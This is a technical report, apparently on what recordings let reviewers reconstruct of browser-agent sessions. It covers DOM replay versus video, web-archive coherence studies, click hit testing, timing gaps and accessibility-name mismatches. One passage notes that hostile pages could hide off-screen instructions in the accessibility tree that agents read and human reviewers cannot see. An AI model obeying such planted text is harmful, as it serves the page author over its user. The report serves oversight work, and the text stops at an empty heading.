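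If the weather widget is an image that the server updates at a fixed address, the replay will show the weather on the day of the replay, not the day of the recording. If it is an embedded page, the result depends on the player. Highlight's *iframe Recording* describes a session replay tool that reloads a frame from its original address, and warns that the replay may show content the user never saw. The sandbox also restricts pages embedded inside it, so a widget that needs scripts to fetch the forecast would probably stay empty, though it might work if the reviewer has turned on canvas replay. A widget whose server sends finished HTML could display the new forecast.

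Browserbase's warning is therefore correct for files and embedded pages that the player fetches, but too broad for text in the recorded DOM. A replay that combines recorded text with newly fetched content can still be very misleading. For example, a product page might show the original name and price beside a new photograph of a different model, and a reviewer could mistakenly conclude that the agent ordered the wrong item.

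Recorders can prevent much of this by storing the files. Dynatrace's *Session Replay* describes saving a page's resources so that later style changes do not alter the replay. A smaller benefit of stored files is that the replay doesn't have to fetch images from the original site's server. Those requests could alert the owner of a malicious site to an investigation.

### Why Cloudflare uses rrweb and Browserbase stopped

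Cloudflare and Browserbase both sell cloud browsers for agents, but they have made opposite choices about recording. Cloudflare offers rrweb recording as a beta feature that developers turn on when they start a session. Cloudflare describes the recordings as lightweight and easy to inspect. They are made up of structured events, so a program can find every click or page change without analysing images. Developers can also download each tab's network activity as a HAR file.

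Cloudflare lists canvas, WebGL, cross-origin frames and media among the limits of its recordings, and warns that busy pages can produce a large volume of events. It also masks every input field by default, which hides what the agent typed. Each tab has its own list of events and replays separately, so a reviewer following an agent between tabs has to line up the timestamps or build a player that does.

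Browserbase chose rrweb because the recordings were cheaper to store and needed no video encoding. It switched to video after customers stopped trusting the replays, some of which looked right at first but were wrong. The company also wanted to run less code in its customers' sessions. It still accepts that in a controlled environment, a DOM recording can capture the meaning of a session better than video.

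Browserbase's complaints about missing canvas drawings and video frames are stronger than its complaints about iframes and shadow DOM. The missing drawings and video follow directly from how DOM recording works. Recording iframes and shadow DOM depends more on rrweb's version and setup, which Browserbase does not specify. Version 2.0.0, for example, includes a fix for nested cross-origin iframes that rrweb had failed to record. Leaving rrweb also doesn't require switching to video. According to Splunk's *Record browser sessions*, Splunk replaced rrweb with its own recorder, which has options to store fonts, images and styles.

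Cloudflare's and Browserbase's accounts are good evidence that these failures occur, but neither gives a figure for how often its rrweb replays differed from the original page, or how often a difference would have changed a reviewer's conclusion. A direct test would record the same agent sessions with rrweb and a screencast, then compare the two at each action. It would need to repeat the comparison weeks later, because a replay that matches on the first day can change when its images and stylesheets do.

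## What has web archiving research found about replaying dynamic pages?

Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine have stored copies of pages for decades, and researchers have measured how often those copies go wrong. Their figures do not apply directly to DOM replay, because an archived page reruns its scripts and an rrweb replay does not. But both can load images and other files long after the recording, and some web archiving methods for finding errors also work for agent sessions.

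### One date for parts from different years

A conventional archive crawler downloads a page's HTML and adds the addresses in it to a queue. It may not reach the page's images and stylesheets until hours or days later. When someone opens the archived page, the archive supplies the nearest capture of each file, whether earlier or later, and labels the whole page with the date of the HTML.

*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) describes a weather forecast page that the Internet Archive dates to 9 December 2004. The page uses 128 other files. The archive captured the earliest of these 1.8 months before the HTML and the latest 8.1 years after it. The replayed page shows rain and cloud icons captured ten hours after the HTML beside a satellite image of clear weather captured nine months after it.

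A long gap between the capture of a page and the capture of one of its files does not prove an error, because a file such as a logo may stay the same for years. Under the framework, a file is temporally coherent with a page if the stored version of the file existed when the archive captured the page. The main evidence is each file's capture time and Last-Modified header, which gives the time of the file's latest change according to the original server.

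Suppose an archive captured a page on 10 June, and the page contains one image:

| Archive captured the image | Last-Modified | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | 2 June | Coherent | The image stayed the same from 2 to 14 June |
| 14 June | 12 June | Violation | This version did not exist on 10 June |
| 14 June | Missing | Probable violation | The server probably generates the image on request |
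| 7 June | 1 June | Possibly coherent | The image may have changed between 7 and 10 June |
| 7 June | Missing | Probable violation | The server probably generates the image on request |
| Never | None | Undefined | The archive has no copy to assess |

Let T₀ be the page's capture time, T the image's capture time and L the image's Last-Modified time. The image is coherent if L ≤ T₀ < T and a violation if T₀ < L ≤ T.

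An archive that has copies from both 7 and 14 June can also compare their contents. The framework counts matching copies as coherent, even if the date in the later copy's header is 12 June. A match is strong evidence but not proof, because the image could have changed and then changed back.

A reviewer can apply the same test when a DOM replay loads an image from the original site. If the agent ran on 10 June and the reviewer opens the replay on 14 June, a Last-Modified date of 2 June suggests the agent's browser showed the same image. A date of 12 June suggests the replay shows a newer one. The test is less reliable when a server sends different visitors different images for the same URL.

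Ainsworth and colleagues then measured how common these problems are. *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages*, a 2015 conference talk by Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, describes the design. They sampled 4,000 web addresses, found archived copies of 2,756 and used one capture of each per month. This gave about 82,000 pages, with an average of about 20 embedded files each. They compared two rules for choosing a copy of each file, testing both with one archive and with several. The Wayback Machine's default rule takes the copy captured closest in time to the page. The alternative also uses Last-Modified dates to look for a copy that is provably coherent.

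With one archive, the alternative rule raised the share of provably coherent files from 47.0% to 65.2%. Provable violations made up between 7.6% and 9.4% of files, depending on the rule and the number of archives. The follow-up paper, *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), found that at most 38.7% of whole pages were temporally coherent, and at most 17.9% were both coherent and complete. Using several archives filled in more of the missing files but reduced coherence.

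A page fails the paper's test if it is missing even one decorative image, so a failing page is not necessarily misleading, although the title could suggest that four in five archived pages are. The talk did not settle how to judge whether a violation matters.

### Old pages with the wrong news

Errors in a page's text can be much more serious. Many sites now use client-side rendering, in which the server first sends a nearly empty page with scripts. The scripts request the content separately, often as JSON, and build the DOM from it. A conventional crawler saves the nearly empty page without running the scripts, so it never requests the content. When someone opens the archived page, the scripts run and the archive returns the copies it has that are closest in time.

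Weigle, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Right HTML, Wrong JSON*, found that many archived copies of CNN's home page mixed content from different dates. From 24 April 2015, the page loaded everything below its main story from separate files, which were pieces of HTML until CNN switched to JSON in October 2016. The Internet Archive rarely captured these files before late July 2016. Of its roughly 17,800 copies of the home page from that period, almost 15,000 combined the page with content from more than two days earlier or later.

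The gap between a copy's date and the date of its stories peaked at 90 days on 8 October 2015. Copies from just before that date showed stories from 10 July, while copies from just after it showed stories from 6 January 2016. CNN sometimes loaded its main story separately too. The researchers found 45 copies dated between September 2015 and July 2016 that all had the same main headline, from late July 2016.

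Readers were unlikely to notice, because CNN's home page did not show a date. The Wayback Machine has a panel that lists the capture times of a page's parts, but the panel leaves out JSON files.

Crawlers that run a real browser largely avoid the problem, because the browser requests the content files as it builds the page. These crawlers are much slower, so archives use them selectively. Capturing the content files more often also helps. After the Internet Archive began capturing CNN's content files regularly, only 526 of 154,917 copies had a gap of more than two days.

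rrweb avoids this failure for text, but the risk returns if a developer keeps only the HTML and some of the network responses, and tries to rebuild the agent's page later. The rebuilt page could show the right product with a price from another day.

### How FidEx finds broken pages

An archive's edits to a page's scripts can also break the page. On the archived Smithsonian National Postal Museum blog, an edited script compares a browser object with the archive's replacement for it. The two do not match, and the resulting error stops the script before it sets up the code that loads the images, so the reader sees gaps even though the archive has the images.

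Zhu and colleagues built a tool called FidEx to find such pages. They define an archived copy as having fidelity if it will eventually produce an identical match for every screenshot that someone could have taken of the original page during the crawl. FidEx tests the page's first load separately from its response to clicks and other interactions.

The definition includes the word "eventually" because many pages keep changing. A screenshot of a rotating banner may show the first offer in the original and the third in a faithful copy. When the researchers compared single screenshots of 80,000 archived pages with the originals, this method flagged 69% as faulty. Of 100 flagged pages they checked by hand, about 70% were false alarms. Counting browser errors was little better, because many errors came from tracking scripts and login features that did not affect what the reader saw.

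Allowing small differences between screenshots did not solve the problem. The best threshold, 99% similarity, reduced the false alarm rate by 10% but raised the rate of missed faults by 5%.

FidEx instead compares what the scripts did:

1. During the crawl, it records the size, style and content of every visible element. It also records each script command that changed an element's appearance.
2. It identifies each command by the browser function and the chain of calls that led to it. It ignores the values, so a banner's switch to the second offer counts as the same command as its switch to the third.
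3. It waits for delayed scripts to run at least once, with a time limit for those that never finish.
4. It repeats these steps on the archived copy and compares elements in the same position. Two elements match if they look the same or if the same commands changed them.
5. It flags the page if any element fails both tests.

FidEx doesn't flag a working banner that shows different offers in the two recordings, because the same code changed it in both. If the archive's edits stop that code from running, its commands are missing from the copy, and FidEx flags the page unless the banner happens to look the same in both recordings.

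With this method, 8% to 9% of the flagged pages were false alarms. Without the waiting step, when FidEx recorded each page as soon as network activity stopped, the rate rose to 26% to 27%. FidEx also misses some faults. The two people who checked 100 pages it had passed agreed that four were faulty.

FidEx found faults on 15% of the 80,000 pages. About two-thirds of the faulty pages looked wrong, and the rest had features that no longer worked. The total share of faulty pages is higher, because the 15% covers only faults caused by the archive's edits to scripts. The researchers had already removed about 17,000 of their initial 100,000 pages because they did not match the originals even with unedited scripts.

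FidEx can also trace many faults to the edit that caused them. The four most common kinds made up more than 60% of the faults it traced. After the researchers spent several months fixing these with the developers of pywb, the software that many archives use to serve pages, the share of pages with faults fell from 15% to 9%. About 30% of the faults that FidEx traced produced no new browser error, so a clean error log is weak evidence that a replay is correct.

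DOM replay avoids these faults, but the problem with screenshots still matters when testing a session recorder. If the replay and the video are even slightly out of sync, animation on the page will look like a recording error. The test should match frames by timestamp and check moving elements separately.

FidEx's definition of fidelity is also too lenient for reviewing an agent. An archived page passes even if its banner shows the right offers at the wrong times, but a reviewer needs to know which offer was showing when the agent clicked the banner.

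### What a recording needs before scripts can run again

Scripts often build the addresses of files as they run, so an archive of every file from one visit may still lack files that a replay requests. For example, a script might request "banner-1280.jpg" in the agent's browser and "banner-1920.jpg" on a reviewer's wider screen. The archive has only the first image, so the second request fails. Other files may depend on a missing file, so one failure can lead to many more.

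Goel, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Jawa*, a design for web archives, list what can make scripts behave differently between visits:

- data on the server
- cookies and other data in the browser
- the type of browser and the size of the screen
- the clock, random numbers and performance timings
- the order in which delayed scripts and downloads finish

Web archiving research has found that differences in the browser and screen between crawl and replay were the main cause of failed requests. An archive can prevent these failures by giving scripts the same values during replay as during the crawl. Addresses that contain a time or random number are easier to handle, because the archive's server can match them to the closest stored address.

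Storing the finished page without its scripts avoids failed requests, but drop-down menus, image carousels and other controls stop working. Goel and colleagues found at least one such control on 91% of the pages they examined. Saving the scripts' memory along with the page would not fully solve this, because browsers do not expose all of it. On 47% of the pages, at least one control depended on the hidden part. Likewise, a DOM replay can show a menu that the agent opened, but a reviewer cannot open a different menu to see what the agent missed.

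Jawa discards scripts that cannot work in an archive, such as code for posting comments, and code that no visitor to the archived page would run. This reduced total storage by 41% on a collection of one million pages. The approach works for archives, whose readers only look at pages, but it is risky for agent sessions. Agents submit forms and change data on servers, so a reviewer may need the discarded code to explain, for example, why an order failed.

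Another option is to record what the scripts did, so that nobody has to run them again. Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Web Execution Bundles*, describe a modified version of Chromium that does this. It produces a bundle of three files:

- a screenshot from the end of the recording
- a HAR file with the resources that the page loaded
- a graph that links each script to its changes to the DOM, its network requests and the browser functions it called

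The researchers tested the bundles on about 8,000 popular sites. They counted how often each site called certain browser functions during the original visit and compared those counts with the bundle's. They also replayed each site from a HAR file and from a WARC file, the format that most web archives use. The bundle's count matched the original in 93% of cases, compared with 54% for each kind of replay. Most of the bundle's mismatches occurred because it had recorded more calls than the original measurement could detect.

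The replays usually made too few calls, partly because some advertisements and bot checks do nothing without a live server. The counts measure only script activity, so a replay with the wrong count may still look right. But the counts are good evidence that rerunning a page is a poor way to find out what its scripts did the first time.

A newer browser can also change the result. Before 2015, Chromium ran scripts from insecure addresses on secure pages, but later versions block them. A reviewer who reruns an old page in a current browser may therefore see a failure that never happened during the session. Anyone who plans to rerun pages should store the browser version with the files.

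For agent sessions, the graph would help a reviewer find which script changed a price or opened a pop-up. The bundle would need more screenshots, because a single final image shows little about the earlier steps.

### Rerunning an agent's actions

Some researchers rerun the agent's actions on the live site instead of replaying a stored page. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test which parts of a page an agent needs on WorkArena, a set of tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. The researchers repeated a successful session's actions in a fresh browser up to a chosen step, removed some elements from the agent's view and let the agent continue.

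The experiment works only if the fresh browser reaches the same state as the original session, so the researchers compared the HTML of the two pages. The raw text never matched, even when the pages were otherwise the same, because each session had its own timestamps, security tokens and automatically generated identifiers.

The researchers therefore normalised both pages before comparing them, removing or replacing the parts they expected to vary. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, analysed the differences and proposed rules, and the researchers checked each rule. The final list has 90 numbered rules and a step that tidies whitespace. Many of the rules are harmless for almost any purpose. For example, one replaces random identifiers with a fixed placeholder, and another does the same for phrases such as "5m ago".

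Other rules remove information that a reviewer may need. They delete the rows of list tables, because these depend on the current state of the database. They also delete status messages and the prices next to catalogue options, and replace record numbers and dates with placeholders. Suppose an agent closes a support ticket in the original session, but the same click fails in the rerun. If the ticket list and the error message are the only visible differences, the normalised pages would match.

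These rules may be reasonable for an experiment on what agents need to read, although the researchers do not report how often a match hid a real difference. For an investigation, the rules should depend on the question. A reviewer who wants to know whether a rerun bought the same item needs to compare prices and order details. The original DOM should also stay in the record, because nobody can recover the deleted rows from a normalised copy.

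## How can a click or keystroke be tied to the element that received it?

An action log often records a click only as a pair of coordinates. To work out which button the agent pressed, a reviewer needs the page's layout when the click arrived and the browser's hit-testing rules.

### How a browser chooses the target

No standard defines hit testing completely. Under W3C's *UI Events* (2024), a working draft of the standard for mouse and keyboard events, a click goes to the topmost element under the pointer that can receive events, but the draft leaves the details to other standards. In a comment on the DOM standard, van Kesteren (2024), one of its editors, wrote that someone still had to define hit testing. Browsers nevertheless follow much the same procedure:

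1. The browser takes a point in the page's viewport and looks for the element in front. It checks elements in the reverse of the order in which it painted them, so a dialog over a form receives the click. A completely transparent layer receives it too, although the layer does not show in a screenshot.
2. It ignores any part of an element that a container cuts off. A scrolling list may show 5 of its 50 rows. The other rows still have positions in the layout, some of which overlap the buttons below the list, but a click there reaches the buttons.
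3. It allows for transforms, which scale, rotate or move an element after layout. If a page enlarges a 100-pixel-wide button by half, clicks across the full 150 pixels reach it. The CSS Working Group's *CSSOM View Module Level 1 Test Suite*, a set of tests for browsers, covers this case.
4. It skips elements whose style rules set the "pointer-events" property to "none". According to WebKit's *The 'pointer-events' property*, the element underneath then becomes the target. Mozilla notes that elements inside the skipped one can still receive clicks if their own setting allows it.
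5. If the element in front is an iframe, the browser converts the point to the frame's own coordinates and repeats the search inside. For a frame whose top-left corner is at (200, 150), a click at (240, 210) on the page becomes (40, 60).
6. It settles on the innermost element. A click on the bin icon inside a "Delete" button can have the icon as its target, so a reviewer has to look at the elements around the icon to find the button.

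Browsers can disagree about which element a click hits near an edge. Hu (2020), in *[cssom-view] Specify subpixel hit testing for Document.elementFromPoint() etc*, lists at least three models. One treats the click as a one-pixel square starting at the given position, and another treats it as a point with no size. At y = 359.5, the square overlaps a button that starts at 360, but the point misses it. Scaled coordinates often contain fractions, so the element calculated for a click near an edge can differ from the one the browser chose.

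A click also involves both a press and a release of the mouse button, and in the W3C draft the browser runs a separate hit test for each. If the two land on different elements, the draft recommends sending the click to their nearest shared ancestor. For example, if the press lands on "Save draft", the page moves, and the release lands on "Send", the click goes to the toolbar that contains both buttons, and normally neither button responds. If a script removes the pressed element before the release, that element receives no click. An action log with one entry per click looks the same in all these cases.

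### Clicks inside shadow DOM

A component with its own shadow tree can hide an event's target from scripts in the rest of the page, including a recorder. In an example from javascript.info (2019), a card contains the label "Name:", which is inside the shadow tree, and the name "John Smith", which the main page supplies. When a user clicks "John Smith", scripts inside and outside the card receive the same target. When the user clicks "Name:", scripts outside receive only the card as the target, a substitution developers call retargeting.

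If a card has "Approve" and "Reject" buttons in its shadow tree, a recorder that stores only the event's target will produce the same entry for a click on either button. If the shadow tree is open, the recorder can tell them apart by storing the event's path, which lists the elements from the innermost target outwards. A recorder outside a closed shadow tree does not receive the part of the path inside that tree.

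When the browser dispatches an event, it fixes the event's path through the page. *Shadow DOM*, a standard browser test by Ito, checks that this path stays the same even if a script moves the target while handling the event. The browser clears the path afterwards, so the recorder has to copy it during handling.

### Three ways to identify the target

Software can query the browser for the element at a given point. React Native's copy of the Chrome DevTools Protocol documentation describes a command that takes coordinates and returns identifiers for the element and its frame. The caller can include or exclude elements that ignore pointer events, and should exclude them when attributing a click, because a real click would skip them.

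A script in the page can run a similar query with elementFromPoint. The browser retargets the result, as required by Niwa's *Shadow DOM and CSSOM View*, another browser test. The script therefore has to repeat the query inside each shadow tree it can reach. A related function, whose proposed definition Stearns posted, returns every element at the point, from front to back. This list can show that "Save draft" was underneath a cookie banner, which the single element returned by elementFromPoint cannot.

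The weakness of a query is its timing. If the software queries the page before the click, the page may change before the click arrives, and if it queries afterwards, the click may already have closed the dialog that contained the button.

The click event avoids this problem because the browser attaches the target when it dispatches the event. rrweb records clicks from these events. A recorder can also store whether the browser marked the event as trusted, which separates real input from events that the page's scripts created. Input sent through CDP is also trusted, so the mark does not distinguish the agent from a person using the same browser. A click event also does not prove that anyone used the mouse, because pressing Enter on a focused button produces one too.

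A missing click event is ambiguous. The click may have landed in a frame without its own recorder, or on a disabled button. A query can return a disabled button even though the button fires no click event.

The remaining method is to match the coordinates to element boxes after the session. It works on old recordings that contain a layout but no events. However, the reviewer's software has to reproduce every step of hit testing, and simple versions go wrong easily:

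- Two boxes can contain the same point, so the software needs the stacking order.
- A square rotated by 45 degrees has a bounding box with twice its area. Half of that box lies outside the square.
- Boxes inside a frame may use the frame's coordinates. The code of Docs.rs' *agentchrome 1.51.0*, a browser automation tool, returns them this way and leaves the caller to add the frame's position.

The software can solve all three problems, but it cannot correct for a layout snapshot from the wrong moment.

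### A click meant for "Save draft"

Suppose an agent is working on an email in a page 1280 pixels wide. The software shrinks the screenshot to 1024 pixels before sending it to the model, and the model replies with a click at (512, 300). Chromium expects coordinates in CSS pixels, the units of page layout, measured from the top-left corner of the main viewport. The software therefore converts the position:

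x = 512 × 1280 / 1024 = 640

y = 300 × 1280 / 1024 = 375

This assumes that the screenshot shows only the viewport and that the software shrank its width and height by the same factor. If the screenshot shows the whole display, the software also has to subtract the page area's position, because the browser's toolbar pushes the page down.

While the model is choosing its action, an 80-pixel banner loads at the top of the page and pushes both buttons down. Both buttons cover x = 512 and x = 640 before and after the move.

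| Button | Vertical span in the agent's view | Vertical span when the click arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "Send" | 280 to 320 | 360 to 400 |
| "Save draft" | 360 to 400 | 440 to 480 |

The click arrives at y = 375 and lands on "Send". The records point to different buttons:

| Record | Button | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | "Save draft" | It states what the agent intended |
| Screenshot the agent received | "Save draft" | In the smaller image, this button spans 288 to 320, and the click is at 300 |
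| Original layout, with scaled coordinates | "Save draft" | 375 is between 360 and 400 |
| Original layout, with unscaled coordinates | "Send" | 300 happens to fall between 280 and 320 |
| Layout with the banner, with unscaled coordinates | Neither | 300 is above both buttons |
| Video frame from just before the click | "Send" | The frame shows the banner, and 375 is between 360 and 400 |
| Browser query before the banner loads | "Save draft" | The buttons have not moved yet |
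| Browser query after the banner loads | "Send" | The buttons have moved |
| Click event | "Send" | The browser ran the hit test when the click arrived |

A reviewer needs both the agent's screenshot and the click event to show that the agent sent the email by accident. With only the screenshot and the action log, the reviewer would conclude that the agent saved a draft, and might look for another cause if the email later turned up in the recipient's inbox. The click event alone would tell the reviewer that the agent sent the email, but they might think it did so deliberately.

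The unscaled match gives the right button because two mistakes cancel out. A reviewer who checks their method on this one click could wrongly conclude that it works.

An agent that clicked "Save draft" by its element reference would probably have avoided the accident, because automation software usually looks up the element's current position, in this case around y = 460, just before it clicks.

### The observation-action gap

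The banner caused trouble because it loaded during the observation-action gap. Jiang and colleagues describe this kind of error in terms of target binding. They write Bind(a, s) for the concrete element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s₁ is the state the agent observed and s₂ is the state when the action reaches the page, the error occurs when:

s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

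The click at (640, 375) binds to "Save draft" in state s₁ and to "Send" in state s₂. Even large changes to the page cause no error as long as the action still binds to the same element.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of page change:

- Interface changes add, remove or move elements. Examples are a cookie notice, a rotating carousel and an advertisement that loads late.
- Data changes alter a value but leave the controls in place. An agent with a limit of $600 might see a ticket for $500 and click "Buy" after the price has risen to $700.
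- Expiring state makes an action invalid after a time limit, as with a one-time password.

Reviewers need different evidence for each case. If the interface changed, the click event's target shows it. In the ticket example, the target is "Buy" both when the agent reads the page and when the click arrives, so the reviewer needs the price at each of those moments. An expired password fits the formal definition less well, because the field and the code are unchanged. For that case, the reviewer needs the time of submission and the server's rejection.

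Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites, including the home pages of eBay and Amazon. All ten agents failed every case with a data change or expiring state. Three agents, which select elements through the page's structure, passed all five cases with interface changes. The other seven failed all five. Midscene, which can read the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, was one of the seven.

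This is strong evidence that clicking by reference protects against layout shifts but does little about changed values. It does not show how often ordinary browsing goes wrong, because the researchers timed the changes on their own pages to fall within the gap. Some real-website cases were also strict. An agent failed if it reported a share price that had changed since it looked, and a person reading out a price that updates every few seconds would often fail too.

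The researchers then added a check before each action. When the agent observes the page, the software attaches one monitor for DOM changes and another for changes in the size of visible elements. Just before the action, it checks both monitors. If either has recorded a change, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

In a test of 14 cases, each run ten times, OpenAI's sample agent failed in every case without the check. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. With the check, no action reached the wrong target in any run. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the period in which a page change could go undetected from about 10 seconds to 0.13. If a page changes once at a random moment in those 10 seconds, the chance that the change falls in the last 0.13 is about 1.3%. In 2,000 further trials with changes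 timed to fall close to the action, five changes got past the check.

A check that cancelled every action would also score perfectly on this test, so the result is weak evidence that the check is usable. The evaluation does not measure how often the check stops a harmless action, and the researchers acknowledge that refreshed advertisements can trigger it. On a page with a live price ticker, it might stop nearly every step. The check may also miss some movement, because the size monitor does not report an element that moves without changing size. A panel that slides over a button through a style change alone might escape both monitors.

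The monitors' output is useful to a reviewer even if the software never cancels anything. In the email example, an entry showing that the new banner appeared between the screenshot and the click would explain why the agent pressed the wrong button.

### Who or what put the text in the field?

Keyboard events have no coordinates. According to the W3C, they go to the element that has focus, or usually to the body of the page if no suitable element has it. If a pop-up takes focus just before an agent types, the text can end up in the pop-up or nowhere, even though the action log looks normal.

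A recording can contain three kinds of evidence about entered text. Keystroke events show which keys went down and up. Field-change events occur around each edit and can include the inserted text and the type of edit, such as typing or pasting. The final value is what the field contains later, usually when the agent submits the form.

The final value can be identical however the text arrived, so the other evidence is what identifies its source:

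| How the text arrived | Keystroke events | Field-change events |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pressed each key | Yes | Yes, for each edit |
| The agent inserted all the text at once | Usually not | Yes |
| Someone pasted it | Only for a keyboard shortcut | Yes, marked as a paste |
| The browser filled in saved details | Depends on the browser | Usually |
| A script set the value | No | Only if the script creates one |

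A search box with suggestions can end up holding text the agent never typed. Suppose an agent types "Lon" and clicks "London" in the list of suggestions, and the page's script replaces the field's contents. The recording then has three keystrokes, a click and a final value of "London". The agent chose that word, even though it never appears in the action log. If the browser fills in a saved home address, the agent may not have chosen the address.

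Keystrokes are a poor guide to the text that ends up in a field. An input method editor, which many people use to write Chinese or Japanese, turns several keystrokes into one character. W3C also gives the example of a handwriting system that suggests "test" before the user rejects it and chooses "text". A page can also alter text by adding brackets to a phone number or cutting off anything past a length limit. W3C therefore suggests using field-change events alongside or instead of keyboard events.

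Values set by script need the most care because many web applications keep their own copy of each field and update it only when a field-change event arrives. If an automation tool changes a delivery day from "Monday" to "Tuesday" without triggering that event, the screen and the DOM can both show "Tuesday" while the application submits "Monday". The difference would appear only in the submitted data or the saved order.

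The final value also omits anything the agent entered and then replaced, such as a wrong account number corrected before submission. A field-change log records both the error and the correction, which helps with diagnosing the agent but also preserves information that the form never sent. If the recorder masks input, the reviewer may learn that a field changed but not what it contained.

Some of the faults that Yin and colleagues planted shift a form's labels out of line with its fields. An agent can then type a surname into the first-name field, and a screenshot will show it beside the label "Surname". But the target of the field-change event identifies the field that received the text.

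### What to log when an action is sent

Most of this evidence disappears within a second or so. Layouts change, the browser discards event paths, and a submitted form may vanish from the page. The software therefore has to store the following with each action as it happens:

- the exact image or tree the agent received, with its capture time
- the image's size, the viewport's size and scroll position, and any cropping or offset
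- the command as the model wrote it and as the software sent it, including converted coordinates
- the elements at the target point just before the action, sorted from front to back, and their frame
- the targets and paths of the press, release and click events
- for text, the focused element, each field-change event and the value before submission
- page changes between the observation and the action

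Each entry needs a step number and a time from a shared clock. Otherwise, if an agent clicks twice within half a second, a reviewer may match the second event to the first command.

The log should also record each element's role, label, position and matching rrweb node number so that a reviewer can find the element in the recording. The identifier that CDP returns refers to an element in a running browser and is of little use once the browser closes. Where several controls share a name, the label should include nearby text, because "Delete" alone does not show which customer's record the agent removed.

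## When do the names in an accessibility tree differ from what the screen shows?

The label a log stores for a control is often its accessible name, the text in the accessibility tree that screen readers and other assistive software use to identify the control. The browser checks several sources for this name in a fixed order. The text on the screen comes late in that order, so the name can differ from the words a person would see.

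### How a browser computes a name

W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a draft standard, sets out the order. The browser first rules out roles that cannot have a name. It then takes these steps and normally stops at the first one that produces text:

1. It ignores hidden elements, unless another element uses them as its label.
2. It looks for aria-labelledby, an attribute that points to other elements on the page, and joins their text.
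3. It looks for aria-label, an attribute that contains the name itself.
4. It looks for a label that HTML provides, such as the label element of a form field or the alternative text of an image.
5. For buttons, links and some other roles, it collects the text inside the element, including text that style rules add.
6. It uses the tooltip.

The two attributes in steps 2 and 3 belong to ARIA, a set of HTML attributes that developers add for assistive software.

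When a control's label contains another control, the browser includes the inner control's current value in the outer control's name. Suppose a checkbox has the label "Repeat every 2 weeks", and the "2" is in a text box. If an agent changes it to "3", the checkbox's name becomes "Repeat every 3 weeks". A program that matches controls by name would then report that a different checkbox had replaced the original.

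### A "Buy now" button with another name

Suppose a shop's page contains this button:

```
<button aria-label="Submit form">Buy now</button>
```

The button is visible and has no aria-labelledby attribute, so the browser uses the aria-label value, "Submit form", as the name. It doesn't check the text inside the button.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | A button that reads "Buy now" |
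| DOM | The text "Buy now" and the aria-label "Submit form" |
| Accessibility tree | A button with the name "Submit form" |

Some tree formats list the text inside a button as a separate entry, in addition to the button's name. A format that lists only each control's role and name omits button text such as "Buy now" when the name is different.

If the user had told the agent not to buy anything, a reviewer watching the video would see the agent press "Buy now" and might conclude that it had ignored the instruction. A reviewer with only the tree might not notice the purchase. The DOM contains both the on-screen label and the name in the tree, but the reviewer also needs the agent's input to find out which one the agent read.

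### Other kinds of mismatch

An aria-label that overrides a button's visible text can become wrong when that text changes. For example, a developer might give a "Start trial" button the aria-label "Start free trial". If a script later changes the visible text to "Pay £30" but doesn't update the aria-label, the button's name in the accessibility tree is still "Start free trial".

An icon button may have no name. For example, a person sees a picture of a bin, but the tree lists only "button". If a row of icons contains several unnamed buttons, a reviewer needs their positions or a screenshot to tell them apart.

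Text added by style rules appears on the screen and in the name, but not in the DOM's text. In the name, the browser joins it to the rest without a space. If a button contains "Pay" and a style rule adds "now" after a small margin, the screen shows "Pay now" while the name is "Paynow". Icon fonts can use the same method to insert a character that the font draws as a bin, and that character can end up in the name, where it means nothing.

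An accessibility tree can contain text that nobody can see on the screen. W3C does not count text as hidden if it is fully transparent, off the screen or behind another object. Off-screen text can also supply the name of a visible control. Developers often use such text to help people with screen readers, for example by adding "opens in a new window" to a link. A hostile page could use the same method to give instructions to an agent that reads the tree, and a reviewer watching the video would see nothing unusual.

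Text can also be visible on the screen but missing from the tree. This happens when a developer sets the aria-hidden attribute to "true", which removes an element and everything inside it from the tree. Developers mostly need this for decoration and repeated content, but it can also remove important text, such as a notice that a ticket is non-refundable. Some pages also apply it to everything behind an open dialog. If the script fails to remove the attribute when the dialog closes, the page stays on the screen but is missing from the tree. HTTP Archive surveys millions of sites, and its *Accessibility* (2025) found aria-hidden on about 66% of websites. That figure includes correct uses as well as mistakes.

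States can also be out of date. The browser tracks whether a standard HTML checkbox is ticked, but for a custom control, the page's script has to update an ARIA attribute whenever the state changes. If a script opens a menu but leaves its aria-expanded attribute at "false", the tree lists the open menu as collapsed. The DOM contains the same wrong value, so agreement between the DOM and the tree does not confirm the state. HTTP Archive found this attribute on about 40% of desktop sites, so many sites could have this error.

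### The "Label in Name" rule

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's standard for accessible websites, include a rule called Label in Name. If a control has a visible text label, its accessible name must contain that text. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* explains that people who operate a computer by voice say the words they see, and the command fails if the name lacks those words.

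The "Buy now" button breaks the rule. A search box labeled "Search" and named "Search for a value" passes, because the name can contain extra words. Differences in capitals and most punctuation do not matter. A recorder could run a rough version of this test whenever an agent clicks, by checking whether the control's visible text appears in its name, and flag clicks that fail, such as the one on "Buy now", for a reviewer.

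A control's name can satisfy W3C's rule on matching visible labels and still leave out something useful. W3C lets developers omit text in brackets, so a field labeled "Date (YYYY-MM-DD)" can have the name "Date". The page then has to supply the format some other way, such as in the field's accessible description, which is separate text that a compact tree may omit. A reviewer reading such a tree could wrongly conclude that the page never told the agent which format to use.

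The rule doesn't apply to controls without a visible text label. An icon button with no name breaks a different WCAG rule, called Name, Role, Value.

WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, gives the example of an image link that shows "Next" but has "Continue" as its alternative text. If a sighted colleague tells a blind user to click "Next", the user cannot find a link with that name. Two people reviewing the same agent session could have the same problem if one has the video and the other has the accessibility trees.

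### How common naming faults are

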